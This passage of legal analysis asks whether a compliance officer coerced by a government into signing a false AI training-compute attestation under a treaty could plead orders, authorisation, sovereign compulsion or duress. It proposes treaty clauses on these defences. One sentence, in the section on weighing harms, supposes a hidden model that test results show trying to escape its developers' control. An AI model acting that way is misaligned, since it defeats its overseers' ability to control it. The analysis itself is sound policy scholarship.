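In *United States of America v. Oliver L. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit agreed that North had no complete defence. It found no coherent rule in *Barker*, because Judge Merhige's reasoning did not match the result he voted for. The court refused to hold that "following orders, without more" could make an illegal act legal, and compared North's request to a "Nuremberg" defence.

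But the judges distinguished between the two convictions for which North had relied on orders. Count 6 required proof that he had acted "corruptly", but not that he knew he was breaking the law. His orders could at most explain his motive for obstructing Congress, and a good motive did not excuse the obstruction.

On Count 9, prosecutors had to prove that North knew it was unlawful to destroy or alter the documents. Anything his superiors had said, even short of a direct order, could affect what he believed. McFarlane, for instance, had told him to "fix" documents so that they matched what Congress had already heard. The majority held that even an unreasonable belief that the conduct was lawful could lead to an acquittal if the jury thought it sincere. Chief Judge Patricia Wald disagreed and would have required the belief to be reasonable.

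The majority said the same rule would apply to someone in a corporation, union or law firm who was charged with a crime that requires knowing the act was unlawful. A compliance officer charged with a wilful false statement under section 1001 could therefore use the ministry's assurances as evidence of an honest mistake, but could not claim obedience as a separate defence.

The D.C. Circuit set aside all three of North's convictions, mainly for a reason unrelated to orders. Congress had compelled him to testify in 1987 and promised that prosecutors would not use his testimony against him, but that testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The court separately reversed Count 9 because of Gesell's limits on the evidence of authorisation. It had also found that the jury might have been confused about which acts Count 9 covered, but withdrew that ground on rehearing in *United States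 v. North*. In 1991 McFarlane testified that North's testimony had coloured his own, and the prosecution ended.

### Pardons and secret evidence

The Office of Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* lists 14 people charged over the Iran-Contra affair. Eleven were convicted, but two of them, including Oliver North, had their convictions overturned on appeal. Only Thomas Clines served a prison term, and it was for tax offences.

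Several of the others had lied to Congress or withheld information from it. A jury convicted Clair George, a senior CIA official, of false statements and perjury in December 1992. President George H. W. Bush pardoned him two weeks later, before sentencing, along with McFarlane and four others. A judge dismissed the case against Joseph Fernandez, a CIA station chief accused of making false statements, after the attorney general refused to release classified evidence the judge considered relevant.

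A government can protect people who lie for it by pardoning them or withholding the evidence, even if they have no legal defence of superior orders. A treaty that relies only on prosecution in the signer's own country is vulnerable to both. Foreign courts can ignore the pardon but may find it even harder to get the evidence.

### East Germany's leaders and the old regime's practice

If the government that protects a signer later falls, its approval may count for much less. After reunification in 1990, German courts convicted three East German leaders over the killing of people who tried to escape across the border. *Victors Justice* reports that Heinz Kessler, the defence minister, was sentenced to seven and a half years; Egon Krenz, the country's last communist leader, to six and a half; and Fritz Streletz, Kessler's deputy, to five and a half.

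In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), three men convicted over East Germany's border policy argued that their convictions were retroactive, because the policy had been lawful in East Germany and nobody there would have prosecuted them for it. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously rejected this argument.

The judges began with East Germany's written law. Its constitution protected life, and its border law allowed guards to shoot only in serious cases and required them to spare lives where possible. The leadership had nevertheless ordered guards to stop escapes by almost any means. The judges held that this practice contradicted the written law so completely that it could not count as law. Kessler, Krenz and Streletz had helped to create the contradiction, so they could not claim to have been misled by it. Such killings were illegal even though East Germany had never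 prosecuted them.

The judges also relied on East Germany's ratification of a treaty protecting the right to life. Under East Germany's criminal code, people who disregarded human rights or the country's international obligations could not use a law, order or instruction as a defence.

The European Court of Human Rights was nearly as strict with a subordinate. In *Case of K.-H. W. v. Germany* (2001), it upheld the conviction of a border guard who had shot a man in 1972, when the guard was 20. Most of the judges thought that even an ordinary soldier could not blindly obey an order that so plainly violated the right to life. In a separate opinion, one judge pointed out that the guard, unlike the three leaders, had not created the gap between the law and the practice.

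### The falsified election of May 1989

East Germany also produced a case about false statements. On May 7, 1989, it held local elections in which voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates. Party officials in Dresden falsified the results to increase the list's reported support. They acted on behalf of the party leadership, which wanted a near-unanimous vote.

The BGH, Germany's highest ordinary criminal court, upheld one-year suspended prison sentences for two of them. Falsifying an election had been a crime under East German law, and the court held that it remained punishable after reunification, even though the elections had been "socialist". Crawshaw reported that Hans Modrow, the party's leader in Dresden and later East Germany's prime minister, at first received only a warning and a suspended fine. In BGH (1994), the judges reversed a partial acquittal after prosecutors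 appealed, and a new trial ended in a nine-month suspended sentence.

Prosecutors also pursued officials who had protected the fraud. They accused the first deputy of East Germany's prosecutor general of blocking investigations despite numerous complaints, and Germany's highest criminal court overturned his acquittal. A ministry official who suppresses an inquiry into false attestations could face similar charges under a later government.

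### How far do the border cases apply to false statements?

If a government outlaws false attestations and then secretly orders people to sign them, its orders would resemble East Germany's border practice. A later court could hold that the published law applied all along. The minister who gave the order would find it particularly hard to object, because they helped create the conflict between the law and the practice.

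The judges in the border cases expected even an ordinary soldier to recognise that an order to shoot an unarmed person was wrong, because it plainly violated the fundamental right to life. A false compute figure does not usually violate a comparable right, so prosecutors could not rely on those cases to fill a gap in the old government's laws.

The Dresden election case is a closer precedent. The officials had falsified a public record for their government, and the court convicted them under a law that same government had passed. Their suspended sentences suggest that a signer convicted after a change of regime might also avoid prison, especially if the lie did not contribute to anyone's death.

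## Would the signer of a false AI attestation escape liability?

A compliance officer who knows that an attestation is false would probably escape conviction only if the ministry credibly threatened someone's life and the officer had no safe way to refuse or get help. A legal duty to assist the state, a threat to the officer's career and most threats of prosecution would not be enough, though they might reduce the sentence. An officer who believed false data from the ministry would usually be innocent without needing a defence.

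No court has tried such a case. Suppose a treaty requires an attestation that no training run exceeded the compute limit, and the court's own law makes it a crime to knowingly sign a false one. A ministry wants an officer at an AI company to sign, although one run did exceed the limit.

### An order with no threat behind it

In the simplest case, a ministry official phones the officer and tells them to sign, without mentioning any penalty. The defence of superior orders fails because a company employee has no military-style duty to obey a ministry, and because anyone who knows a certificate is false can see that signing it is wrong. A civil servant might have a duty to obey but would still lose on the second point.

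The authorisation defence would require a law that let the ministry approve the lie. In the US, if the offence requires knowing that the act was unlawful, a jury could also acquit an officer who sincerely thought the ministry had that power, but few juries would believe that a compliance specialist thought so. Foreign sovereign compulsion and duress both fail because nothing would have happened to the officer for refusing.

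Executives do receive government instructions whose legal force is unclear. Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that the administration's new Super Intelligence Task Force had told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their products. A company could follow that directive without deceiving anyone, because it called for disclosure.

### A legal duty to assist the state

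A statute that compels cooperation could give a government's order more weight. The *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep its secrets. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare described the law as a move from "defense" to "offense" because it creates affirmative duties to provide access, cooperation or support. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center (2023) warned that Chinese law may compel Chinese nationals working for American companies to help with investigations.

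The law does not mention false statements. It gives its powers to the state security, police and military intelligence agencies, so an industry ministry could not invoke it alone. It also requires those agencies to stay within their powers and gives citizens a right to report those that exceed them. If China had made false attestation a crime, an agency that demanded one would arguably be exceeding its powers, and an officer who refused would not be obstructing lawful intelligence work. Few people would risk making that argument against an intelligence agency in a Chinese court, but a foreign judge who read the text would have little reason to find that it required the false attestation.

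The closest US equivalent is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War statute. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that Title I of the Act lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts for national defence. Title VII includes a power to gather information. Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) notes that the Biden administration used this power to make AI companies report on their training and safety tests. Because the power is meant for gathering information, it is a poor basis for ordering a company to give false information about its training runs.

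Title I is not much better suited to the purpose. Lawyers disagree about whether it can force a company to supply something it does not already offer. Under the current regulations, a company can normally reject an order for a service it does not perform, and developers do not sell false compliance statements. The president might be able to use Title I to make a developer carry out a large secret training run, which would break the treaty but would not require anyone to deny the breach.

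The DPA does contain an unusually broad immunity. Under section 707, as published on govinfo, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Most of the Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, but section 707 has no expiry date. The administration was still using the Act in October, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

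An American officer who received a written DPA order to sign would have a real argument under section 707. Prosecutors could reply that an order to lie is not an order under the Act, and that Congress was thinking of companies sued for delivering late to civilian customers. Courts have considered the section mostly in civil cases. If the order covered only the training run, the officer would have to argue that the lie resulted "indirectly" from complying with it. That argument is weaker because the officer could have carried out the run and refused to sign.

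Congress can explicitly excuse inaccurate corporate records for national security, and it did so in section 13(b)(3) of the Securities Exchange Act. A company that cooperates with a national security agency can be exempt from the duty to keep accurate books, but only under a specific written directive that rests on presidential authority. The directive expires after a year unless the agency renews it. If a country had a similar law for AI attestations, the authorisation defence might well succeed there, although the law itself would probably breach the treaty.

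A statute also helps a company that pleads foreign sovereign compulsion in a US court, because the judge can read it. But a general duty to assist does not require a company to make a particular false statement, and the Supreme Court rejected a similar plea in *Continental Ore* because Canadian law had not required the conduct. A duress defence depends on the penalty for refusing, which under the Chinese law is workplace discipline, a warning or up to 15 days' detention, unless the refusal is a separate crime.

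### Silence and falsehood

Courts are likely to be less forgiving when a law forces someone to lie than when it forces someone to stay silent. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), a Swiss company suing in the United States had failed to hand over bank records because Swiss law made disclosure a crime. The Supreme Court held that the company should not lose its case merely for failing to produce the records, and called fear of prosecution "a weighty excuse for nonproduction". The company had told the court that it was withholding the records, so it misled no one.

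Some internet companies have relied on the same distinction by publishing statements that they had never received a secret surveillance order. Their theory was that the government could forbid them to reveal an order but could not make them keep publishing a statement that had become false. Reddit's statement disappeared from its transparency report in 2016. No US court has ruled on the theory. Rozenshtein asks whether forcing a developer to retrain its model would be compelled speech under the First Amendment, and a forced signature is much more obviously speech than a change to a model's training.

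A secrecy law can therefore explain why the officer did not tell inspectors about the hidden run, but not why the officer signed a false attestation. The officer could usually refuse to sign without giving a reason. A government could argue, however, that refusing discloses the secret, because a missing attestation would alert the inspectors. Even then, the officer could resign or ask to certify only the facts they were free to discuss.

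On paper, at least, an officer may also have much less to fear from declining to sign than from confessing to the inspectors. In China, giving state secrets to a foreign body normally brings five to ten years in prison under Article 111 of the Criminal Law, far more than the 15 days for obstructing intelligence work.

### Threats to a job or a licence

The US government's dispute with the AI developer Anthropic shows how much commercial pressure a state can apply. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth met the company's executives on February 24, 2026. He wanted Anthropic to drop its contractual bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. If it did not agree by 5 p.m. on February 27, his department would designate it a supply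 chain risk and cut it off from government partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that these measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. A second designation, under a different statute, was still in force in early September (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026, *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"*). A Pentagon official also said that the company remained a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*).

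In June the government used export controls instead. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a June 12 directive that gave no specific details of the security concern. It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two models, and the company disabled both for all customers to comply. The administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the US advocacy group ARI, calls the result a de facto licensing scheme.

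None of these demands required anyone to lie. But a government that can shut down a company's main product in an evening could use the same threat to make an officer sign a false attestation. The officer's plea of duress would still fail, because the defence does not cover the loss of a job or a licence. The threat would not support a defence of superior orders or authorisation either, because it does not create a legal duty to obey or give the ministry the power to approve the lie.

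Foreign sovereign compulsion is the only defence for which commercial penalties can be serious enough. A foreign developer that risked losing its licence could probably meet that requirement, but it would still have to persuade a US judge to extend the doctrine to a statement meant to deceive people abroad. An American company could not use the doctrine to excuse a false statement made under pressure from its own government, because that government is not a foreign sovereign.

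Prosecutors could also cite Anthropic as evidence that refusal is possible. The company refused Hegseth's demand and had a preliminary injunction by the end of March. In June it obeyed the directive but publicly disagreed with it. The signer of a false attestation cannot comply under public protest in this way, because the protest would reveal that the attestation was false. An officer in a country without independent courts could fairly reply that refusing and seeking an injunction was not possible either.

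### Threats of prosecution or detention

A ministry might instead threaten the officer personally. Wilfully disobeying a valid DPA order is a crime punishable by up to one year in prison. Rozenshtein thinks a company that received such an order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a court to block it, which can take only days. An American officer who signed without first asking a court to block the order would find it hard to show that there was no reasonable legal alternative.

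Duress would probably fail in US federal courts, in England and before a tribunal that copied the Rome Statute, unless imprisonment also carried a serious risk of injury or death. German law gives the officer the best chance, because its defence also covers threats to physical liberty. The plea would be strongest if an agency had threatened to hold the officer secretly and without trial. A threat of fifteen days' detention under a published statute is harder to assess, because a German judge would have to decide whether a state can lawfully detain someone for refusing to lie. The judge might also conclude that an officer who expected release after fifteen days should have refused.

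The ministry may also threaten the officer over something unrelated, such as an old tax offence. If the officer did evade tax, the ministry is threatening a lawful prosecution for an improper reason. That is blackmail in the ordinary sense, but it would rarely support a plea of duress.

Superior orders and authorisation fail as defences for the same reasons as before. Foreign sovereign compulsion still has the problem of deception abroad, although the penalty is clearly severe enough.

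### A threat to someone's life

Suppose the ministry has arrested the officer's brother, and an official says the brother will die in custody unless the officer signs by Friday. Two relatives of other employees have already died that way. The ministry has taken the officer's passport, and the local police answer to the same minister.

Duress should succeed on these facts in all four national systems. The threat is serious, specific and close in time, the officer has no obvious way to escape it, and signing a false document is much less serious than letting someone die. A tribunal using the Rome Statute's definition would probably acquit too.

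The plea could fail if the facts were slightly different. If the threat were a vague remark about what happens to disloyal families, courts that followed the ICC's ruling in Al Hassan would call it an abstract danger. If treaty inspectors had interviewed the officer alone that week and could have moved both brothers to safety, the officer would have had a reasonable alternative. The plea could also fail if the officer were telling the truth but had no evidence.

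The other three pleas add no further defence. The order does not excuse the signature on its own, but it helps to prove that the threat came from the ministry. The company might still be liable, because duress protects only the officer, and other managers who knew about the hidden run may not have been under threat.

### False data from the ministry

In the last version, the officer did not know that the attestation was false. This could easily happen if the developer trained its model in a government data centre and the ministry supplied the usage figures. It is less plausible if the developer used its own chips, because the officer could read their logs.

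If the offence requires knowledge, an officer who did not know the attestation was false needs none of the four pleas, because the prosecution's case fails. But courts do not let people avoid guilt by deliberately staying ignorant. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An officer who saw a suspiciously round compute figure and told colleagues not to send the power bills could fall within that rule. Carelessness would not be enough unless the offence also covered careless statements.

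### The results

The table shows the likely outcome for a company officer. S marks a result that follows from settled law, and A marks one that rests on argument.

| What the ministry did | Superior orders | Authorisation | Foreign sovereign compulsion | Duress | Where the choice of court matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gave a bare order | Fails (S) | Fails unless a law let the ministry approve the lie (S) | Fails (S) | Fails (S) | Some US offences require knowing the act was unlawful (S) |
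| 2. Cited a secrecy law or duty to assist | Probably fails (A) | Probably fails unless a statute gives immunity (A) | Probably fails (A) | Fails unless refusal brings a grave penalty (S) | A foreign court need not apply the home country's immunity (S) |
| 3. Threatened the officer's job or the company's licence | Fails (S) | Fails (S) | Probably fails (A) | Fails (S) | Mainly affects the sentence (S) |
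| 4. Threatened prosecution or detention | Fails (S) | Fails (S) | Probably fails (A) | Usually fails (A) | Germany may excuse someone facing unlawful detention (A) |
| 5. Threatened a life | Fails (S) | Fails (S) | Probably fails (A) | Succeeds if there was no safe alternative (S) | The accused must prove duress in US federal courts but not in England (S) |
| 6. Supplied false data that the officer believed | Not needed (S) | Not needed (S) | Not needed (S) | Not needed (S) | A court could convict if the offence covers carelessness (S) |

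### How the court changes the answer

In the home country, the officer's best protection is the government's lack of interest in prosecuting, which lasts only as long as that government is in power. After an election, new prosecutors could charge the officer under a law that was in force all along, so the punishment would not be retroactive. Prosecutors must bring most US federal charges within five years, which may help the officer. Immunities such as section 707 would also be most effective at home.

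A government that takes power after a dictatorship falls may have more time to prosecute. In 1993 Germany passed a law that suspended the limitation period for crimes that East Germany had left unpunished for political reasons. A new government's courts would probably give little weight to the ministry's secret approval if the old regime's published law had banned false attestations. They might be more sympathetic to a signer who had been threatened, since judges who had lived under the old regime would know what its security service did to people who refused.

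A foreign state that received the attestation has no reason to honour secrecy laws or immunity granted by another country that used them to deceive it. The officer would have to rely on the foreign state's law of duress, so the place of arrest could decide the case. An officer who signed to avoid secret detention might be acquitted in Berlin but convicted in London. However, an official who signed for the state might have functional immunity, which would prevent a foreign court from considering the duress defence at all.

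A treaty tribunal would apply whatever defences its founders chose. If they copied the Rome Statute, it would probably convict an officer who signed under threat of ordinary imprisonment and acquit one who signed to save a brother from imminent death.

### Signing again every quarter

If attestations followed the 90-day schedule that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty sets for chip registers, an officer would sign at least four a year. Each false one could be a separate offence, and the officer would need a defence to each.

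A threat that excuses the January signature may not excuse the one in April. If the officer took the threatened brother to a conference abroad in March and both came home without telling anyone, duress would be very hard to plead for the April signature. US law already requires people to act once the pressure eases. In *United States v. Bailey*, the Supreme Court held that prisoners who claim duress for an escape must show a genuine effort to surrender once the threat has lost its force. The offence of making a false statement is normally complete when the signer files it, so later silence would not undo a good defence for the January statement. That silence could be a separate offence if the treaty required signers to correct their errors.

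Signing repeatedly does not always weaken the officer's defence. The brother may remain in custody all year, and German courts accept that a long-lasting danger can still count as present. If a colleague refused to sign in April and disappeared in May, the threat in July would be easier to prove.

Repeated attestation weakens claims of honest mistake. An officer might believe a vague legal opinion once, under a tight deadline, but by the fourth attestation they have had about nine months to check it. Someone who innocently used false data in January and discovered the truth in February would be signing knowingly if they used the same data in April.

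### Taking the job in the knowledge of likely pressure

Courts may deny the defence of duress to people who chose to put themselves in danger. After the events of 2026, no senior executive at an AI developer could claim to be surprised by government pressure, so prosecutors could argue that the officer who signed the attestation should never have taken the post.

The Model Penal Code denies the defence to anyone who "recklessly placed himself in a situation" where duress was probable. English judges developed their similar rule for gang members and drug dealers, and it is unclear whether they would apply it to someone who took a lawful job in a repressive country. The ICC's judges counted Al Hassan's decision to join an armed group against him, but he knew the group's goals when he joined.

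German law also expects people in certain roles to accept danger, so a firefighter normally cannot use the danger of a fire as a defence. Prosecutors might try to extend this rule to an official signer whose job is to resist government pressure, but compliance officers have no comparable duty to risk their lives. A court would be even less likely to expect an officer to accept danger to a relative.

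An American executive could foresee lost contracts and export controls from the record of 2026, but not murder, and those commercial threats could not support duress anyway. The officer's plea should fail if they took the job knowing that the ministry had killed or jailed a predecessor for refusing to sign and was still hiding training runs. It should survive if they knew only that the government was generally repressive. A stricter rule would drive careful people in such a country away from the post and leave it to people willing to lie.

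### Weighing the harms

A false AI attestation could lead to no harm or, if the treaty's drafters are right, to human extinction. Suppose an officer thinks that concealing a run raises the chance of extinction by one in a million. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, that is an expected loss of about 8,200 lives. Measured this way, even a very small risk would outweigh the brother's life, so hardly any signer who took the treaty's purpose seriously could plead duress.

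Courts do not generally weigh harms by multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, for good reason. The officer would be guessing at the probability, and the catastrophe would also depend on what engineers, managers and officials did later, whereas the brother's death would follow directly from a refusal. Inspectors are also unlikely to rely on the attestation alone, so one signature may change the overall risk very little. This is awkward for the treaty's supporters, because the more inspectors rely on signatures, the more harm a false one does.

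The legal tests differ in how they treat a remote catastrophe. Under the Rome Statute, the accused must not have intended to cause a greater harm than the one threatened, and intent includes awareness that a result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An officer who knew only of a small risk would pass that test, though judges could still ask whether signing was a reasonable response to the threat. Cassese's test in Erdemović compares the crime with the threatened harm more directly. German law can excuse the accused even if the threatened harm was not the greater one, although a gross mismatch can count against them.

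A workable approach would be to judge proportionality by what the officer knew about the hidden run. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 operations is so low that many runs above it would produce models no more dangerous than those already on sale. An officer who concealed one of these to save a brother's life should easily meet the proportionality requirement. The plea becomes much weaker if the officer had read test results showing that the hidden model was trying to escape its developers' control and knew that the ministry planned to keep training it. The officer would then no longer be guessing at a remote danger, and a judge could reasonably find that saving one life did not justify hiding that danger from every other government.

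## Could a treaty rule these defences out in advance?

Negotiators could rule out the defence of superior orders in one sentence, and two human rights treaties already do so for torture and enforced disappearance. Ruling out duress would be a mistake, because a signer coerced by the government would then have little reason to admit that the attestation was false. A better rule would allow the defence of duress only to signers who report the coercion once they safely can.

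*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has articles on training limits, research, inspections and enforcement, but no rule about orders, duress or any other criminal defence. Such a rule was less necessary because the draft requires penalties only for restricted research. Negotiators who made false attestation an offence would have to decide which defences to allow.

### Treaties that exclude orders

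Article 2(3) of the United Nations' *Convention against Torture*, adopted in 1984, prevents a torturer from using an order from a military superior or a civilian authority as a "justification". Unlike Article 33 of the Rome Statute, it makes no exception for a subordinate who thought the order was lawful. The UN Committee against Torture, which monitors the convention, asks governments whether a subordinate can lawfully oppose an order to torture and what recourse is available.

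The word "justification" leaves a defendant a little room to argue that an order can excuse torture even if it cannot justify it. The committee does not read the article that way, but an AI treaty could avoid the argument by stating that an order is not a "defence".

Article 2(3) does not mention threats. A prison guard who tortures because his commander is holding a gun to his head would base his defence on the threat rather than the order. Prosecutors might turn to Article 2(2), which rejects "exceptional circumstances" of any kind as a justification, but its examples are war, political instability and other public emergencies, so it probably does not cover a threat to one guard.

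The convention on enforced disappearance, adopted in 2006, deals with states that secretly detain people and then deny holding them. Under Article 6(2), no "order or instruction from any public authority, civilian, military or other" can justify an enforced disappearance. That wording would clearly cover a phone call from a ministry. Article 23 requires states to guarantee that they will not punish anyone who refuses such an order. Article 7 lets them reduce the sentence of a participant who helps find the victim or identify the people responsible. None of these articles mentions duress.

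Governments are now considering a treaty on crimes against humanity, and the United Nations draft articles of 2019 would also exclude superior orders as a defence. The draft does not mention duress, and a United Nations summary of debates in 2023 and 2024 records a remark that the draft did not address people coerced into committing the crimes. A 2016 United Nations report explains that countries differ on defences such as duress and usually treat them as part of their general criminal law. A treaty that excludes only superior orders therefore probably leaves duress to each country.

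### The Harvard Sussex draft

The closest precedent for an arms control treaty is a proposal that governments never adopted. Crawford, Dugard, Heymann and colleagues (1998) wrote *A Draft Convention to Prohibit Biological and Chemical Weapons* for the Harvard Sussex Program, a research group. The convention would make it an international crime to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile or use these weapons, or to assist anyone who does. It does not list false declarations as a crime, but knowingly signing one to hide a weapons plant could count as assistance.

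Article II(3) of the draft rules out the defences that the accused acted in an official capacity, on a superior's orders or instructions, or "otherwise in accordance with internal law". The reference to internal law would be valuable in an AI treaty because a compliance officer could not then defend a false attestation by citing a national statute that required people to assist the intelligence services.

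The draft convention keeps a defence for people who reasonably believed that it did not prohibit their conduct. According to the *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, this defence should protect unwitting subordinates, but an official cannot establish it merely by relying on an order. At the *Workshop on International Criminalization of Biological and Chemical Weapons* (1998), a participant had worried that a defence of reasonable belief would conflict with the rule against pleading superior orders.

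The conflict would be easier to manage in an AI treaty. Under *A Tentative Draft*, only the international agency can authorise a training run above the ceiling, and two-thirds of its Executive Council must agree. A ministry could not grant a secret exemption by itself, so an officer who believed it had, without asking the agency, would struggle to show that the belief was reasonable.

Neither the articles of the Harvard Sussex draft nor the commentary on its defences mentions duress. Article VIII requires prosecutors to handle these cases as they would any other grave offence under their own law, which suggests that national rules on duress would apply.

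### Leaving the matter to national law

An AI treaty could leave defences unmentioned, as many treaties do. *The Defence of Superior Orders*, an article based on a 1991 lecture, calls it "perhaps surprising" that neither the Geneva Conventions nor their 1977 protocols deal with the plea. Of the seven treaties used as models for the Harvard Sussex draft, on crimes such as hijacking and hostage-taking, only the Convention against Torture ruled out superior orders as a defence.

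If a treaty did not address these defences, a government could criminalise false attestation and also pass a law excusing anyone who signed on a minister's instructions. Other states could complain that this defeated the treaty's purpose, but they could not point to a clause that forbade it. An officer in that country would have little legal reason to refuse even a bare order.

Suppose instead that the ministry threatens to kill the officer's brother. The officer would have reason to sign and then avoid travelling to countries with strict duress laws. Confessing later would be risky, because the officer might not know which country would prosecute or what its courts would accept.

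### Excluding orders but not duress

A clause modelled on Article II(3) of the Harvard Sussex draft would stop governments from protecting signers in this way. An officer who was ordered but not threatened would have a stronger reason to refuse, and could show the ministry the clause. The officer's position would be stronger still if the treaty also copied the disappearance convention's guarantee that states will not punish people who refuse.

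The officer whose brother was in danger would still sign. National rules on duress would continue to apply, so an officer who later confessed would not necessarily be convicted. But the officer would have little legal reason to confess, because they would not usually lose the defence by staying silent.

Excluding only the defence of superior orders could also encourage staged threats. A signer willing to lie for the government could ask for a threatening letter and keep it in case of a trial. Prosecutors would then have to show that the letter had not caused the signer to sign.

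### Narrowing duress as well

Negotiators could limit duress to threats of death or serious injury and require the signer to prove the threat, or they could abolish the defence for false attestations. Either rule would make national laws more alike. It would also give a signer threatened with two weeks in a cell more reason to refuse, because even a German court could no longer excuse the signature on the ground of unlawful detention.

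Abolishing the defence would do little to change what an officer does when someone's life is at stake. Suppose an officer thinks that signing carries a one in ten chance of eventually serving five years in prison, or six months on average, and that refusing would probably get a brother killed this week. Even a much longer sentence would not persuade most people to refuse.

The officer would therefore sign, and would then have a strong reason to hide the lie, because confessing would mean admitting a crime with no defence. The ministry could then stop threatening the brother and rely on the officer's fear of prosecution to keep the training run secret.

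A narrower rule that kept the defence for threats to life would avoid most of this problem, but it still would not give the officer a reason to come forward.

### Keeping duress for signers who report

A reporting condition would provide that reason, because the officer could plead duress only after telling the treaty agency about the false attestation and the threat, as soon as it was safe to do so. US law already places a similar condition on escaped prisoners who plead duress. A participant in the 1998 workshop suggested an amnesty for technical workers who testified, because fear of prosecution might otherwise discourage defections.

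Suppose the officer signs in January to save the brother, and in March both attend a conference abroad. Under a reporting condition, the officer would keep the January defence by reporting the threat, but lose it by going home without telling anyone. A signer who had arranged a fake threat would be less likely to report it, since that would expose the lie the signer wanted to protect.

*A Tentative Draft* already contains much of what a coerced signer would need. It provides for anonymous reporting, safe-conduct travel documents and secure transit. It also protects family members and close associates put at risk by a disclosure, which could cover the brother.

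The treaty would have to define "safely" with care. A private interview with inspectors may be safe for the officer but not for a brother who is still in custody, so the test should cover everyone the ministry has threatened. A fixed period, such as 30 days after the first safe opportunity, would be clearer than a duty to report "promptly". The treaty should also forbid prosecutors from using the report against the person who made it, because otherwise lawyers would advise their clients to say nothing. Someone who reported late could still receive a shorter sentence, so that coming forward would always be worthwhile.

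A determined ministry would respond by taking the officer's passport and keeping the officer's brother in the country. The officer could then stay silent without losing the defence, and the inspectors would learn nothing. To make this harder, the treaty could require signers to attend regular interviews abroad and require governments to let them bring close relatives. A government that refused to let a signer's family leave would give the inspectors a reason to investigate.

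### Is it fair to the signer?

The moral objection to abolishing duress is that it punishes people who had no fair chance to obey the law. Supporters could reply that a hidden AI project might kill everyone, and that a judge could still impose a light sentence. But even a light sentence would leave a coerced officer with a criminal conviction for doing what most people would have done, and the conviction would deter almost nobody in the same position. The judges who refused to let duress excuse Erdemović were ruling on the killing of innocent people, and most false attestations don't kill anyone.

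The objection is weaker against excluding superior orders as a defence, because an officer who faces no threat can refuse. It is a bigger problem for the reporting condition. An officer's silence in March does not change whether they could have resisted in January, so it seems wrong to remove the excuse for January.

Negotiators could answer this by leaving the January defence alone and making failure to report a separate, less serious offence. That would punish the officer only for not reporting. The officer would have less to lose, so the incentive to report would be weaker. But this might be the better choice if national courts found the stricter condition unjust.

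### Would states accept it?

States have resisted limits on the plea of superior orders before. Maogoto notes in *The Superior Orders Defence* that opponents of the failed 1977 proposal were worried about military discipline. Some scholars also think current proposals go too far. Van Sliedregt argues in *Criminalization under National Law* that a treaty on crimes against humanity should allow the plea when the order was not manifestly unlawful.

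The argument from military discipline is weak for attestations, because nobody has to sign one in combat. The United States, China and Russia have also all ratified the Convention against Torture, which bars superior orders as a defence. However, none of the three has joined the convention on enforced disappearance, so negotiators could not assume that they would accept such a rule again.

A government could also join the treaty with a reservation, a statement that it does not accept a particular clause. Negotiators can forbid reservations, as they did in the Rome Statute and for the main articles of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a government might then refuse to join, and an AI agreement without the United States or China would achieve little. If negotiators had to compromise, they should give up the special rules on duress before the clause on orders, because a government that insisted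 on letting its signers plead orders would give the others good reason to distrust what those signers sign.

### Will the state that ordered the lie enforce the clause?

A government that orders false attestations is unlikely to prosecute the people who sign them. It can also protect the signers without formally recognising superior orders as a defence. In 2005 the US Congress gave interrogators of foreign terrorism suspects a defence if officials had authorised their methods and a person of ordinary sense would not have known the methods were unlawful. In 2009 the attorney general said the Justice Department would not prosecute interrogators who had relied in good faith on its legal advice. A ministry could try to protect a signer with a similar legal opinion.

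The usual answer is to require every member state to prosecute or extradite any suspect found on its territory. The Harvard Sussex draft includes this duty and forbids states to refuse extradition on the ground that the offence was political. According to the commentary, many countries will not extradite someone for an offence that carries less than a year in prison, so a government could block extradition by punishing false attestation with a small fine.

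States can enforce a duty of this kind against each other, though slowly. In 2005 Belgium asked Senegal to extradite Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, to stand trial for torture and other crimes. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Senegal had breached the Convention against Torture and had to prosecute Habré without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

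An official who signed for the state might still have functional immunity abroad. In the debates on crimes against humanity, delegations generally agreed that removing official position as a defence would not affect the procedural immunity of foreign officials. Britain's House of Lords relied on the Convention against Torture when it denied immunity to Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet in 1999. However, torture under that convention requires official involvement, whereas a company employee can sign a false attestation without any. An AI treaty should therefore expressly remove functional immunity for this offence, or a foreign court might never consider the clause on superior orders.
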